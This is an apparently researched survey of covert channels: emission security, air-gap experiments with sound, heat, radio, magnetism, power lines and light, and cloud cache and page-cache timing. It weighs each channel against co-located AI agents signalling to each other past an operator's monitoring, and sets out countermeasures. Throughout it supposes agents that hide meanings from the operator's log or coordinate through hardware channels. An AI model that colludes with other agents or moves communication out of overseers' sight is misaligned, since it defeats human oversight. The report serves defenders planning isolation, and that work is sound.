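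The US government still builds to these rules. A January 2023 directive makes radio-frequency countermeasures mandatory in all new Navy facilities for intelligence material, according to *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Special Access Program Facilities (SAPF)*, a briefing for Navy construction staff (Lynch and Heup, 2024). The 2023 criteria also require cabinets for visitors' phones to be at least 3 metres from equipment that processes unencrypted secrets, the same distance that NSA recommended for transmitters in 1995.

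Outside such facilities, the standards are less clear. In *Background on TEMPEST*, a Congressional Research Service memorandum, Jaikaran and Benson (2026) found no uniform policy across the federal government. They noted that Congress's audit office last reviewed the subject in 1986 and apparently did not examine whether the countermeasures worked. In a letter that Senator Ron Wyden's office (2026) published in March, Wyden and Representative Shontel Brown asked the audit office for a new review that would cover the threat to private companies and the cost of building countermeasures into consumer electronics.

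Jaikaran and Benson also found emanations less worrying because ordinary hacking works so well that few attackers need them. Equipment to detect the signals is easy to buy, but it is less clear how much skill a real attack takes. Similarly, two agents that can hide a second meaning in a logged message have little use for radio. Physical channels become more attractive to them as the operator gets better at finding hidden meanings in the log.

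### Software that changes what a machine emits

Emission security disappeared from the open literature during the 1970s, according to *Emission Security*. It came back in 1985, when the Dutch researcher Wim van Eck described reconstructing the picture on a computer screen from a distance with a modified television set. This alarmed the computer security industry because people could build the equipment at home. IEEE gives a range of up to 1 kilometre for the tube monitors of the period, using a directional antenna.

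Van Eck had exploited a side channel, a signal that leaked without help from anyone at the screen. In 1998 Markus Kuhn and Anderson showed that software can make many of a PC's compromising emanations weaker or stronger. Weakening them is a cheap defence that needs no metal shielding, but an attacker who gets a program onto the machine can use it to strengthen them. Anderson explains in his chapter that the program can also vary the stronger signal to carry stolen data past a company's firewall. This is a covert channel, because the software sends the signal deliberately, and researchers have since built many radio channels on the same principle.

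For AI agents, the 1998 result matters more than the 1985 one. An agent with a command line cannot attach an antenna to its server, but it can choose what the server computes, which can affect what the server emits. The 1998 result also makes equipment tests less reassuring. A laboratory can measure what a machine radiates while running the laboratory's own test programs, but a program written to maximize radiation might exceed those measurements. It is unclear from the public parts of the standards how far the limits allow for such programs.

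### Two machines inside the boundary

TEMPEST protects a boundary against a listener outside it, and two co-located agents are normally both inside it. At a site with 20 metres of inspectable space, a machine 1 metre from the sender receives about 400 times as much power as a listener at the edge. With 100 metres, the ratio is about 10,000. A site could therefore satisfy every TEMPEST rule with a wide margin while a strong signal passes between neighbouring racks.

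In the US guidance, NSA no longer recommended any gap between red computers and black equipment if the inspectable space was larger than 100 metres. The remaining distances applied to black lines that left the space or connected to a transmitter. Red computers could also connect to one another. Two agents that both work on secret files would count as red, so the colour rules would not keep them apart.

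The part of the guidance closest to the case of two agents is a chapter on sensitive compartmented information, material from intelligence sources that only specially approved people may see. To save money, the chapter allowed this material to share a distribution system with other secrets. It set strict limits on accidental disclosure, such as a chance of no more than one in a million that the material reached the wrong user. It accepted faint crosstalk from one circuit to the other, even though someone could still read it with "a deliberate instrumented attack". NSA considered such an attack unlikely because only people with US security clearances could get close enough to attempt it. The systems for the two kinds of material also generally shared the building's power and grounding.

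That was a reasonable judgment about staff whom the government had investigated, but an operator cannot rely on it for agents. Operators monitor agents because nobody has established whether they are trustworthy, and agents already have the access that NSA expected to deny to attackers.

Nothing in the public documents certifies that two devices in the same room cannot signal to each other. The 1992 US test standard measures the electromagnetic emissions of individual devices in a laboratory. NSA warned in its installation guidance that a complete system can emit signals beyond its boundary even if every device in it meets the standard, because cables and grounding also affect emissions. Level A comes closest to covering devices in the same room, since it assumes a listener within a metre, and two level A machines would probably make a poor radio link. But they could still signal through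 heat or a shared power supply. The Department of Defense's soundproofing criteria for rooms do not provide this assurance either, since they protect conversations from being overheard by accident and are not intended to stop deliberate interception.

Jaikaran and Benson pointed out that cloud computing brought several TEMPEST countermeasures as a side benefit, since a data centre runs many computers at once and keeps them at a distance from the public. This protects better against a receiver in a van outside than against one in the next rack. Thousands of servers are about equally far from the van, so their signals blur together there. But when a receiver is 1 metre from the sender, a similar server 10 metres from the receiver contributes only a hundredth of the sender's power, so it takes a hundred such servers to cause as much interference as one at the sender's distance.

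Some of the separation rules would still help an operator, and the most useful may be those that remove receivers. Most servers have no antenna or microphone, so an agent listening for radio or sound would need some other device within reach. NSA recommended banning wireless systems in secure facilities and transmitters in areas where people process secrets, and the current criteria keep phones out. An operator who does the same in a server room removes, at little cost, much of the equipment that an agent could misuse as a sensor.

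The next step is to use separate power circuits and optical links, which remove conductors that two machines would otherwise share. Unlike distance, these measures work as well for neighbouring racks as for neighbouring buildings. Planning for the red and black rules also has some value, because someone has to list every cable, pipe and duct that connects two areas. That list is the physical counterpart of Kemmerer's table of shared resources.

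The operator would have to assign the colours according to which agents may communicate, though, rather than which machines hold secrets, and treat any two agents that may not communicate as red and black to each other. Separating every pair among the 1,000 agents of the Fermat run this way would take 1,000 machines, each with its own power circuit or filter and a metre of clear space. It is more practical to sort the agents into a few groups whose members may communicate, and to give each group its own room. These rules cannot separate agents that share a processor, because there is no space between them to widen or shield and no cable to filter.

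## Air-gap experiments with sound, heat and vibration

TEMPEST rules protect a boundary, so they don't address whether two ordinary machines inside it can exchange messages on purpose. Researchers have tested this on air-gapped computers, which have no connection to any outside network. They assume the isolated computer already has hostile software on it and test whether that software can get data out. In most of these experiments, the receiver is a phone. In a few, ordinary computers both sent and received, which is the arrangement closest to two agents on neighbouring machines.

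### Sound between laptops

*On Covert Acoustical Mesh Networks in Air* (Hanspach and Goetz, 2014) describes a network of five business laptops that communicated through their built-in speakers and microphones. The software came from a system for communication under water, where radio barely carries. The sounds were too high-pitched for the people in the room to hear.

The range test used two laptops facing each other in a corridor about 25 metres long. Messages crossed 8.2 metres at about 20 bits per second with no bit errors. The 2013 version, which used slightly lower-pitched sounds, reached 19.7 metres. In a second test, the five laptops stood in a mixed office and laboratory, 2.8 to 6.2 metres from their neighbours, and passed messages along a chain. A message held up to 11 characters and took about six seconds per hop. Every message arrived intact, though some had to be retransmitted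 automatically. The chain could carry keystrokes from one laptop to another, which then emailed them out of the building.

The laptops needed a direct line of sight because reflections from walls and doors were not enough. A person walking between two laptops could interrupt the link, but conversation in the room made little difference. At 20 bits per second, the channel carries 216,000 bytes a day, or roughly 36,000 words. Addresses and error checks use part of that capacity. At 11 characters every six seconds, one hop carries about 158,000 characters a day.

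The simplest countermeasure is to switch off the speakers and microphones. For machines that need sound, Hanspach and Goetz tested a software filter that removes sounds too high to hear, and it stopped all inaudible transmission. They also proposed a trusted program that would sit between the audio hardware and everything else, look for hidden signals and lower their pitch until the user could hear them. Both ideas rely on somebody being there to listen. In an empty server room, two programs could communicate with audible sound, which the filter lets through.

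### Sound without microphones

Many secure sites ban microphones for this reason. *MOSQUITO* (Guri, Solewicz and colleagues, 2018) describes a way around the ban. A loudspeaker is built much like a microphone, and the sound chips in many desktop computers let software turn an output socket into an input. A program can therefore pick up sound, though poorly, through a speaker or a pair of headphones. This fails with most computer speakers today because they are powered, and their amplifiers pass signals in one direction only. It can still work with most headphones, which are unpowered.

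Two speakers three metres apart transferred a one-kilobit file at 166 bits per second, with about 1% of the bits wrong. By the capacity formula, errors at that rate reduce the usable speed by about 8%. Between four and nine metres, the team had to slow to 10 bits per second to keep the errors at 1%. For two pairs of headphones, the team measured a test tone instead of sending a file, and calculated an upper limit of 250 bits per second within about three metres. Music and speech barely interfered, but the signal weakened considerably as the speakers were turned away from each other.

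The faster rate comes to 1.8 million bytes a day and the slower one to 108,000. The daily figure for the faster rate is a long extrapolation, since one kilobit takes only six seconds to send.

Guri and colleagues thought that banning all speakers and headphones would give complete protection but inconvenience users. Powered speakers also offer protection, and the NSA had already suggested amplifiers for this purpose in its 1995 installation guidance. An operator can disable the sound chip in the computer's firmware or block software from switching the sockets, though advanced malware can evade the block. Devices that emit masking noise cover at most one room, and detectors may miss a distant transmitter.

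### Heat between neighbouring computers

A processor gives off more heat the harder it works, and computers contain thermometers to guard against overheating. *BitWhisper* (Guri et al., 2015) used these two facts to send data in both directions between adjacent desktop computers, with no added equipment.

When the two machines were side by side, running one at full load raised the other's temperature reading by 1°C in three minutes and by 4°C in 26 minutes. Each additional centimetre between them delayed the first degree by about 20 seconds. At 30 to 35 centimetres the reading never rose by more than 1°C, and beyond 40 centimetres the receiver detected no change. The resulting data rate was 1 to 8 bits per hour. The 2015 draft gives no error rate.

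The speed of heat transfer depended on the layout. When one computer lay on top of the other, the lower one detected heat from the upper one after five minutes, while detection in the other direction took 12 minutes. In the middle of a room, with no wall or furniture to hold the warm air, the first one-degree rise took 25 minutes. Ordinary office work on the receiving computer did not disturb the reading.

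A program inside a virtual machine that was assigned half of the processor's capacity still warmed the neighbouring computer by 3°C, almost as quickly as a program running outside a virtual machine. A virtual machine limits what an agent or other software inside it can read and write, but running that software still heats the physical processor.

At eight bits per hour, heat can carry 24 bytes a day, or about four words, and at one bit per hour only 3 bytes. The laptops of Hanspach and Goetz were 9,000 times faster than the higher rate. Sending a 256-bit key at eight bits per hour would take 32 hours, and *BeatCoin* (2018), a paper on stealing cryptocurrency keys, largely dismisses heat for key theft because it is so slow. Eight bits per hour is also far below the 1985 auditing threshold, but a one-bit signal to begin would take only seven and a half minutes.

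Distance is an effective countermeasure here. The metre that NSA recommended between some red computers and black equipment would have been more than enough.

A building's cooling system can send a signal much farther. In *HVACKer*, Mirsky, Guri and Elovici (2017) used an office air conditioner to send a message to a desktop computer three metres away at 40 bits per hour. The channel is one-way, but one system can send to every computer in the rooms it cools. Mirsky and colleagues recommended disconnecting the cooling controls from the internet and recording room temperatures. They also suggested watching for programs that read a computer's thermometers unusually often, since an ordinary user's program can read them without special permission.

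### Senders without speakers

Other experiments replaced the loudspeaker with parts that nearly every computer has. These methods all need a recording device nearby, usually a phone that the attacker also controls.

In *Fansmitter* (2016), Guri, Solewicz and colleagues sent data as sound by varying the speed of a desktop computer's fans. A phone one metre away received 15 bits per minute, and phones at four and eight metres received 10. The tests took place in a working laboratory with seven workstations and the air conditioning on, but each recording contained only an eight-bit pattern. The software needs a driver that lets it set the fan speed. Water cooling removes the fan noise, but Guri and colleagues thought it too expensive for wide use.

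*POWER-SUPPLaY* (2020) turned the faint whine of a power supply into a signal by varying the load on the processor. The method needs no special permission, and its code consists of ordinary calculations. At 50 bits per second, the signal reached one metre with 10% errors. One desktop managed 10 bits per second at 2.4 metres with 5% errors, and another reached six metres at 5 bits per second. The paper's conclusion gives a maximum of 50 bits per second and a distance of 2.5 metres, but these measurements do not support the two together. Software that looks for suspicious loads would raise false alarms, because many legitimate programs load the processor in similar ways.

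*DiskFiltration* (2016) used the sound of a hard disk's moving arm to send data, which a phone, a watch or a laptop can pick up. Solid-state drives have no arm, so switching to them closes this channel. In *AiR-ViBeR* (2020), fan vibrations carried data through a table to a phone lying on it. Keeping phones off the table stops this, and vibration damping also helps.

| Channel | Distance | Rate | Bytes per day | Main countermeasure |
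|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop speaker to laptop microphone | 8.2 m | 20 bits per second | 216,000 | Remove or disable audio hardware |
| Speaker to speaker | 3 m | 166 bits per second | 1,800,000 | Ban speakers and headphones |
| Speaker to speaker | 4–9 m | 10 bits per second | 108,000 | Ban speakers and headphones |
| Power supply to phone | 2.4 m | 10 bits per second | 108,000 | Ban phones and other recorders |
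| Fans to phone | 8 m | 10 bits per minute | 1,800 | Ban phones, or cool with water |
| Air conditioner to desktop | 3 m | 40 bits per hour | 120 | Isolate the cooling controls |
| Desktop to desktop by heat | Up to 0.4 m | 1–8 bits per hour | 3–24 | Move the computers apart |

The daily figures assume continuous transmission and make no deduction for errors.

### From the office to the data centre

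Almost all of these tests took place in offices and laboratories. Servers usually have neither speakers nor microphones, so the two fastest channels in the table would not work in most racks. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024), a survey of the field, points out that removing audio hardware is impractical in many workplaces because the computers can then no longer play sound. Few people would miss sound on a server, so the measure is more practical there. Small parts are easier to overlook, however. *SPECTER* (2026), which is mainly about signals sent through USB power, cites an earlier attack called CASPER that used the small speaker on a computer's motherboard.

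Nearly every air-cooled server has fans and power supplies, but there is little direct evidence that these can be used to send signals from a server. *POWER-SUPPLaY* tested six types of computer, including one IBM server, whose signal was weak and which was left out of the data-rate tests. *Fansmitter* tested a desktop and argues that the result extends to servers. An agent in a virtual machine probably cannot set the fan speed directly, but it can make the fans speed up by working the processor hard.

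Background noise in a data centre gives only partial protection. *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers* (2026) cites trade reports of 85 to 95 decibels in air-cooled aisles, far louder than the laboratory used for the fan experiment. This noise should do a lot to mask a fan signal, since the neighbouring fans make the same kind of sound. It would probably mask MOSQUITO's signals less, because the main tones of fans are low and those signals were so high that music and speech hardly affected them. *Machine Learning Based Framework for Estimation of Data Center Power* (2020) used recordings from a real data centre with several tenants to estimate servers' power use from the sound of their fans. A microphone in such a room can therefore pick up useful information even when no one is trying to send any.

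Liquid cooling removes some or all of the server fans, which could otherwise be used to send signals, but it also makes the room quieter. The same trade reports put liquid-cooled halls at 65 to 75 decibels. If background noise falls by 20 decibels, the same sound could be audible up to ten times as far away. An operator who changes to liquid cooling therefore has more reason to keep phones and other recorders out of the room.

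Recent papers have mostly extended these experiments to more office equipment. *PIXHELL* (2025) made sound with a computer screen, and *SmartAttack* (2025) used a smartwatch as the receiver. Neither device is normally part of a server rack, but a technician might well wear a smartwatch while working on one.

Heat is harder to dismiss, because servers have thermometers and often stand closer together than desktops do. Mirsky and colleagues found that a computer with an open case warms up more slowly and cools faster, so they expected servers in open racks to receive more slowly. They mentioned, but did not test, an older suggestion that servers in one rack could signal to each other, and they left a planned experiment in a server farm for later. They also noted that operators hold a server room at a steady temperature, so a repeated rise and fall would stand out. However, *Exploiting a Thermal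 Side Channel for Power Attacks in Multi-Tenant Data Centers* (Islam, Ren and Wierman, 2017) showed that recirculating hot air carries information about how much power other tenants are using. Two cooperating agents could presumably use this effect to communicate, though probably very slowly.

Heat carries data much faster within one machine than between two. *Thermal Covert Channels on Multi-core Platforms* (2015) ran a sending program and a receiving program on separate cores (the independent processing units of a chip) of an Intel server. The operating system kept the two programs strictly apart, but the receiver could read the temperature of its own core. The channel reached 12.5 bits per second, or 135,000 bytes a day, more than 5,000 times the best rate between two desktops. Partitioning the cores did not stop the channel, because they share a piece of silicon. Cloud providers normally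 deny programs access to the temperature readings, which would disable this receiver.

That defence has a gap where customers can rent an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rewire, because they can build a thermometer from its circuits. *Security of Cloud FPGAs* (2020) describes a demonstration at the Texas Advanced Computing Center in which one user heated a chip and left, and the next user measured the warmth. *Security Evaluation of Thermal Covert-channels on SmartSSDs* (2023) found the same effect in a storage device containing an FPGA, where the heat remained measurable for up to a few minutes. The sender and receiver don't have to run at the same time, so running two agents at different times does not close this channel. The operator would also have to let the hardware cool before giving it to the next agent.

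## Air-gap experiments with radio, magnetism, power lines and light

Isolated computers can sometimes exchange messages by sound or heat, but with radio, magnetic fields, power lines and light they can usually only send. They have no antenna, magnetic sensor or camera that a program could read, so the signal has to reach a separate device, such as a phone, a radio receiver or a probe on a power cable. Two AI agents on neighbouring servers would therefore find receiving harder than sending. Most of the published experiments come from Mordechai Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, which also did much of the work on sound and heat. They build on work by Kuhn and Anderson, who found in 1998 that software can change what a machine emits.

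### Radio from cables and memory

*AirHopper* (Guri, Kedma and colleagues, 2014) used a desktop computer's video cable as a transmitter. The cable carries the picture to the monitor as rapidly changing voltages, which make it emit radio waves, so a program that chooses the picture can influence those waves. The receiver was a Samsung phone that ran the attackers' software and had a built-in FM radio, with the headphone cable as its antenna. The video cable emits radio waves even when the monitor is off, so a user may notice nothing.

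The phone received 13 to 60 bytes per second, or roughly 100 to 480 bits. Near the lower rate, a 100-byte password file took 8 to 10 seconds and a half-megabyte document took 11 to 15 hours.

Shielded cables greatly reduce AirHopper's range but don't stop it. The signal reached about 7 metres with three types of shielded cable and 22 metres with an unshielded extension cable. Phones in adjacent rooms could pick up signals from the long, unshielded cables that people use for projectors. By the open-space formula for radio, that difference in range corresponds to about 10 dB of shielding, whereas an excellent metal enclosure provides 100 dB. An enclosure around the whole computer, known as a Faraday cage, should therefore stop AirHopper completely, and Guri's group later accepted that such cages defeat most air-gap channels. In 2014 Guri and colleagues recommended properly shielded cables and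 zones where nobody may carry a phone.

Servers already have some protection because most run without a monitor. The receiver has to be very close when the server has no display cable to act as an antenna.

Other parts of a machine can still emit radio signals after the video cable is removed. Guri's 2024 survey lists radio channels that use memory, USB connections, network cables and disk cables, and *RAMBO* (2024) is another experiment with memory. Every server has memory, and it can transmit data quickly. *TEMPEST-LoRa* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares earlier results. In one, memory transmitted 100,000 to 300,000 bits per second over less than 3 metres. In another, the signal reached up to 137 metres, but at no more than 14 bits per second. Both needed a software-defined radio, a general-purpose receiver that does its decoding in software.

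Sun and colleagues' own experiment is probably the most worrying of the recent ones with radio. They again used a video cable, but made its emissions imitate LoRa, a long-range radio standard for low-power devices such as environmental sensors. Unmodified commercial LoRa receivers accepted the signals as valid messages. Many such receivers are already in place and can forward what they receive over the internet, so an attacker who relies on them doesn't have to infect a phone or plant a radio.

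Outdoors, the signal reached 87.5 metres at a setting that carries at most 1,160 bits per second. The team defined maximum distance as the farthest point where a correct 24-bit message still arrived. In an office, the signal carried 21,600 bits per second over 10 metres and almost as many over 40. It also passed through a concrete outer wall 30 centimetres thick.

Every cable in these tests had metal shielding. Sun and colleagues concluded that existing shielding fails against their method and called for new kinds. But their argument is about shielded cables, and a Faraday cage that weakens signals by 100 dB should still reduce a range of 87.5 metres to almost nothing. Sun and colleagues considered jamming impractical because it would disrupt legitimate LoRa traffic and other wireless equipment nearby, including medical devices.

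### Magnetic fields through a metal cage

*ODINI* (Guri, Zadov and colleagues, 2018) describes a magnetic signal that a Faraday cage does not stop. A processor draws more current when it works harder, and the current produces a magnetic field. Slowly changing magnetic fields pass through ordinary metal, which is why a compass still works inside a Faraday cage. A program can therefore signal to a magnetic sensor outside the cage by varying the processor's load.

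The team put a desktop computer in a Faraday cage and detected its signal with a sensor one metre away. In tests of three computers at one metre and 1 bit per second, the error rate was zero for the server, 10% for the desktop and 20% for a small-format computer. Ten bits per second worked at 20 centimetres, but at 40 centimetres at least a quarter of the bits were wrong. The top rate of 40 bits per second was free of errors only when the sensor was almost touching the machine.

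The short range is a matter of physics. At some distance from a small source, a magnetic field B falls with the cube of the distance r:

B ∝ 1/r³

Doubling the distance leaves an eighth of the field, a loss of 18 dB, compared with 6 dB for radio in open space. The desktop's field fell by a factor of 76 between 10 centimetres and one metre, rather than the 1,000 that the formula predicts, presumably because the current flows some way inside the case and the sensor was therefore more than 10 centimetres from the source. A more sensitive instrument would extend the range, but each doubling of the range requires it to detect a field eight times weaker.

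Guri, Daidakulov and Elovici (*MAGNETO*, 2018) replaced the laboratory sensor with the compass chip in a phone. The phone received 5 bits per second without errors only within about 3 centimetres. At 12.5 centimetres the rate was 0.2 bits per second with 10% errors, and beyond 15 centimetres the noise was stronger than the signal. Airplane mode does not switch off the compass chip, and a Faraday bag, a small shielded pouch for phones, lowered the signal-to-noise ratio at 7 centimetres only from 7.2 to 5.6 dB. The attacker's app needs just a basic permission, because phone makers don't treat the compass as a means of communication.

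AirHopper's radio signals can cross a room but not a closed metal enclosure, while the magnetic signals of ODINI and MAGNETO get through the enclosure but hardly reach beyond the desk. To protect against both, a site could block the radio signals with an enclosure and keep phones and other magnetic sensors a few metres away. Servers don't normally contain such sensors. The site could also use magnetic shielding or drown out the magnetic signals with a strong field generator, but both are much more expensive, and a shielded room requires special alloys and weighs several tons.

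Both teams also found, as with heat, that running the sender inside a virtual machine barely weakened the signal.

### Power lines

*PowerHammer* (Guri, Zadov and colleagues, 2018) varied the processor's load in a similar way but measured the effect on the power supply, using a probe that clamps around a cable without cutting it. With the probe on the computer's own power cable, a desktop sent 1,000 bits per second without errors. A server sent 100 bits per second without errors and 300 with about 5% errors, but at 500 a quarter of the bits were wrong. At the electrical panel that supplies the whole floor, the desktop's signal was much harder to pick out, and the rate dropped to 10 bits per second with 4% errors.

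Noise from other equipment caused most of this drop. Indoor wiring weakens such a signal by only about 10 dB per kilometre, so distance gives almost no protection.

Filters may not help much. Guri and colleagues argued that their signal varies too slowly for most commercial filters to remove. Protecting against a probe on the computer's own cable would also require a filter at every outlet or inside every power supply. The operator could instead run random background work to obscure the signal, which wastes computing power, or monitor the current for suspicious patterns, which may be unreliable on a noisy line.

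The hard part for two agents in a data centre would be the probe. Some racks have power meters that software can read, and an agent with access to the readings could use those instead. This would be far slower because the meters report only at intervals, and an operator can easily withhold the readings from agents that don't need them.

### Lights, screens and USB power

Light was one of the earliest media in this field. Loughry and Umphress sent 150 bits per second with keyboard lights in 2002, according to *CTRL-ALT-LED* (2019), in which Guri's group tested modern keyboards. The group reached up to 4,000 bits per second with a hard disk activity light in *LED-it-GO* (2017), and more than 1,000 bits per second per router status light in *xLED* (2017). Disk and network lights flicker all day, so a few extra flashes attract less attention than a blinking keyboard.

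The receiver needs a line of sight to the light. A video camera that takes 60 pictures a second will generally read no more than about 60 bits per second from one light, so the highest rates require a dedicated light sensor. Guri's survey gives ranges of tens to hundreds of metres for remote cameras, including cameras on drones. The range would hardly matter in a windowless server room, but the room's own security camera might have a good view of several hundred status lights. Taping over the lights stops this, although technicians use the lights to find faults. Guri's group has also hidden data in a screen's brightness and in images too faint to see, but few server racks have screens.

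In an experiment called aIR-Jumper, the group used security cameras and their infrared night-vision lights to exchange data in both directions over hundreds of metres. This is one of the few channels covered here that could carry instructions into an isolated network. Two agents could use it only if each controlled a camera.

The newest experiments use more ordinary equipment. *Visible-Spectrum Optical Covert Channels in Commodity Smart Lighting* (2026) extends the optical work to smart lamps. In *SPECTER*, from October 2026, Choi, Jung and Yoon of Korea University controlled the power state of devices plugged into a USB port. A charging phone received 0.2 to 0.25 bits per second by detecting when charging started and stopped. A mouse's light sent 1 bit per second, by turning on and off, to anyone who could see it. The researchers also picked up a radio signal, but only when the antenna touched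 the USB cable.

Choi and his colleagues reported that the sender needs administrator rights, and that the switching can cause notifications on the computer or make a device stop working. Of the five accessories they tested, three worked as a channel on their Windows laptop and none worked on their Ubuntu desktop. They suggested recording changes in the state of USB devices as security events, because existing tools mainly monitor the data that passes through the port.

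| Medium | Experiment | Distance | Rate | Receiver | Main countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, to a phone | AirHopper, 2014 | 7 m with shielded cable, 22 m without | 100–480 bits per second | Phone with FM radio | Faraday cage, phone-free zone |
| Radio, to a commercial receiver | TEMPEST-LoRa, 2025 | Up to 87.5 m | Up to 21,600 bits per second at shorter distances | LoRa receiver | Faraday cage, no video cable |
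| Magnetic field | ODINI, 2018 | 1 m | 1 bit per second | Magnetic sensor | Keep sensors a few metres away |
| Power line | PowerHammer, 2018 | Computer's own cable, or the floor's electrical panel | 1,000 bits per second, or 10 | Current probe | Suitable filters at every outlet, locked panels |
| Status lights and screens | LED-it-GO, 2017 | Line of sight | Up to 4,000 bits per second | Light sensor, or a camera at lower rates | Cover the lights, block the view |
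| USB power | SPECTER, 2026 | Phone on a cable, or line of sight | 0.2–1 bit per second | Charging phone or an observer | Record USB power events, ban phones |

### Objections and replies

These attacks require hostile software to be running already on the isolated computer, and a common objection is that getting it there is the hard part. Guri's group replied that attackers have done it. In 2008 a worm called Agent.btz got into classified US military networks on removable drives, and Stuxnet, the best-known case, also crossed an air gap. They thought it reasonable to assume that most similar cases remain unpublished.

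This objection has little force for AI agents, since the operator installs the possible sender and lets it run code. The agent's level of access still matters. An ordinary program can use the magnetic and power-line channels, even from inside a virtual machine, but the USB channel requires administrator rights.

A better objection is that the attacker needs a receiver. Guri's group answered that employees carry phones to their desks every day, and an attacker can infect a phone without its owner's knowledge. For the magnetic sensor, they cited COTTONMOTH, a radio hidden in a USB plug, which appeared in the documents leaked by Edward Snowden, as evidence that spies plant such devices. LoRa receivers weaken the objection further because other people have already installed them.

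None of these methods helps an agent much, since it can't carry a phone into the server room or clamp a probe to a cable. The operator can ban phones and other wireless devices, as secure facilities already do, and deny agents access to camera feeds, power readings and building sensors.

These channels are too slow for large files but not for short messages. Guri's group has always presented them as a way to steal passwords and encryption keys. In the ODINI tests, the desktop sent 1 bit per second at one metre with 10% errors. By the capacity formula, that is about 0.53 reliable bits per second, enough to send a 256-bit key in eight minutes. Sending the same key over USB power at 0.25 bits per second would take about 17 minutes, not allowing for errors.

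Sending a 100-gigabyte file would take 14 months at TEMPEST-LoRa's top rate, but only 31 days at 300,000 bits per second, the highest rate for channels that use memory. Not all of these channels are slow, then, though few attackers could keep a radio within 3 metres of a server for a month.

It's harder to judge how much the laboratory conditions improved the results. AirHopper and MAGNETO each used a single model of phone. In the power-line tests, the team sent 200 random bits three times at each rate. No errors in 600 bits is still compatible with a true error rate of about 0.5%, though a rate that low would make little practical difference.

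The surroundings matter more. Guri and colleagues' laboratory had desktops, network equipment, office lighting and a television, and they considered it representative of places where people use computers. They conceded that a real attacker would not know in advance which part of the spectrum was quiet. A data centre has many more machines on each electrical panel than their laboratory did, so even 10 bits per second may be too high an estimate there.

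Other work on the sending computer also interferes with the signal. Intensive calculation greatly increased the errors on the power line, and in the MAGNETO tests it cut the signal-to-noise ratio from 9.0 to 3.4 dB. A server busy with other customers' work would probably make a poor transmitter. An agent that has most of a machine to itself is better placed to transmit because its own work is the main load.

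Guri's group has argued since 2014 that the whole attack chain is complicated but within reach of a skilled and persistent attacker. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why such an attacker would choose one of these channels over something simpler.

### What real attackers have used

Most attackers seem to have used a simpler method, USB drives. The security company ESET (2021) reviewed all publicly known malware frameworks (sets of malicious programs that work together) for attacking air-gapped networks. It counted 17, some built 15 years apart. All were for spying, targeted Windows and used USB drives to move data into or out of the isolated network. About half could carry data in only one direction. ESET found no case of actual or suspected covert transmission by radio, sound, light or similar means. It knew of alleged sightings, but no public analysis of one had passed peer review.

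The finding seems to hold up. ESET was slightly more cautious at one point, writing that "practically all" of the frameworks moved data by USB drive, but it named no exception. Guri would have had good reason to cite a real attack that used one of his channels, but the malware his 2024 survey describes as reaching real isolated networks spreads on removable drives. One example is USBCulprit, discovered in 2020, which hides encrypted copies of documents on a USB drive and waits for someone to plug the drive into a computer on another network.

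Guri mentions WispRider, which also spreads by USB and which the security company Check Point reported in June 2023. According to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*, ESET later found that the group GoldenJackal had also used USB drives to steal data from European governments' air-gapped systems at least three times.

This record may be incomplete. Security companies find new malware largely through reports that their products send back, and computers on an isolated network send none. Several of the 17 frameworks were active for years before anyone exposed them, and ESET knew three of them only from leaked documents. The record may also be biased towards USB drives, because an infected drive eventually gets plugged into a connected computer that runs security software, whereas a radio signal leaves nothing to analyze.

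Still, a spy would prefer the drive because it holds gigabytes, can carry commands in as well as data out, and fits in the pocket of someone allowed into the building. ESET concluded that defenders should first block the techniques used by known malware and address the exotic channels afterwards.

The same order of priorities makes sense for AI agents, except that their easy route is a shared file store or database instead of a USB drive. An operator has little reason to shield the racks before checking the contents of shared files.

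## Virtual machines that share a processor in the cloud

Two programs on the same processor need only a clock to communicate, whereas most air-gap channels need a phone, a probe or a camera near the sender. Cloud companies have faced this problem longer than AI developers, because they rent virtual machines on the same computer to customers who have no reason to trust each other. A recent survey, *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), still calls leaks through processor caches particularly worrying for public clouds.

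### Why software isolation leaves timing open

The hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, controls which memory and devices each one can use. It has much less control over how long an operation takes, because that also depends on what the other virtual machines are doing with the same hardware. For this reason, Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues consider the ordinary isolation between processes too weak to protect secrets from hostile code on the same machine, in *Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves*.

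A cache holds only a small amount of recently used data. If one virtual machine works through a lot of data, it pushes its neighbour's data out, and the neighbour's next read takes longer. The delay reveals that another virtual machine was busy, but not what data it was using. Programs also compete for the path to main memory and for the disk.

Shared storage can also leak information by making reads faster instead of slower. An operating system keeps recently read parts of files in spare memory, called the page cache, so a second program that reads the same file gets it sooner. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (Abudraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stronger isolation hides this difference. The tests began with ordinary containers, which share the host's operating system, followed by Google's gVisor sandbox, which handles most of a container's system requests itself,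 and several kinds of virtual machine.

The signal persisted wherever both sides could access a file that the host was caching. Virtualization added noise but did not remove the signal, and unrelated activity on the machine sometimes strengthened it. In a test on a WordPress website, the signal was clear enough to distinguish several actions by users and administrators. Two cooperating programs could use the same effect as a covert channel. AI agents are well placed to do this because an operator often starts many of them from one image, so they read the same files.

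### Amazon's cloud in 2009

In *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009) found that customers of Amazon's EC2, a commercial cloud, could work out where in the cloud a virtual machine was running, check whether two virtual machines were on the same computer, and place their own virtual machine on the same computer as a chosen target. Once there, they could learn some information, though it came through slowly.

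The crude approach was to start many virtual machines and check which computers they ran on. Over 18 days, 1,785 virtual machines ran on only 78 computers, which they shared with 141 of the 1,686 targeted web servers (8.4%). More attempts would not have helped much, because the first 510 virtual machines had already shared computers with 90% of those 141 servers.

Timing the launch worked much better, because Amazon's system tended to put virtual machines from different accounts on the same computers if they started at about the same time. When the team started 20 virtual machines within about five minutes of a target's launch, at least one ended up on the target's computer in 12 of 30 trials. This is the study's well-known 40% figure, though with 30 trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 58%. The attempt cost a few dollars, and in a separate experiment waiting two days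 did not lower the success rate.

The team then measured three covert channels between virtual machines on one computer. The cache carried about 0.2 bits per second, the memory bus 0.006 and the hard disk 0.0005. Nobody had tried to make the last two fast. The disk channel was still fairly dependable. Of 62 five-bit test messages, 60 arrived intact and the other two had one wrong bit each. Under the 1985 thresholds, all three channels were slow enough to accept, and only the cache channel was fast enough to warrant auditing.

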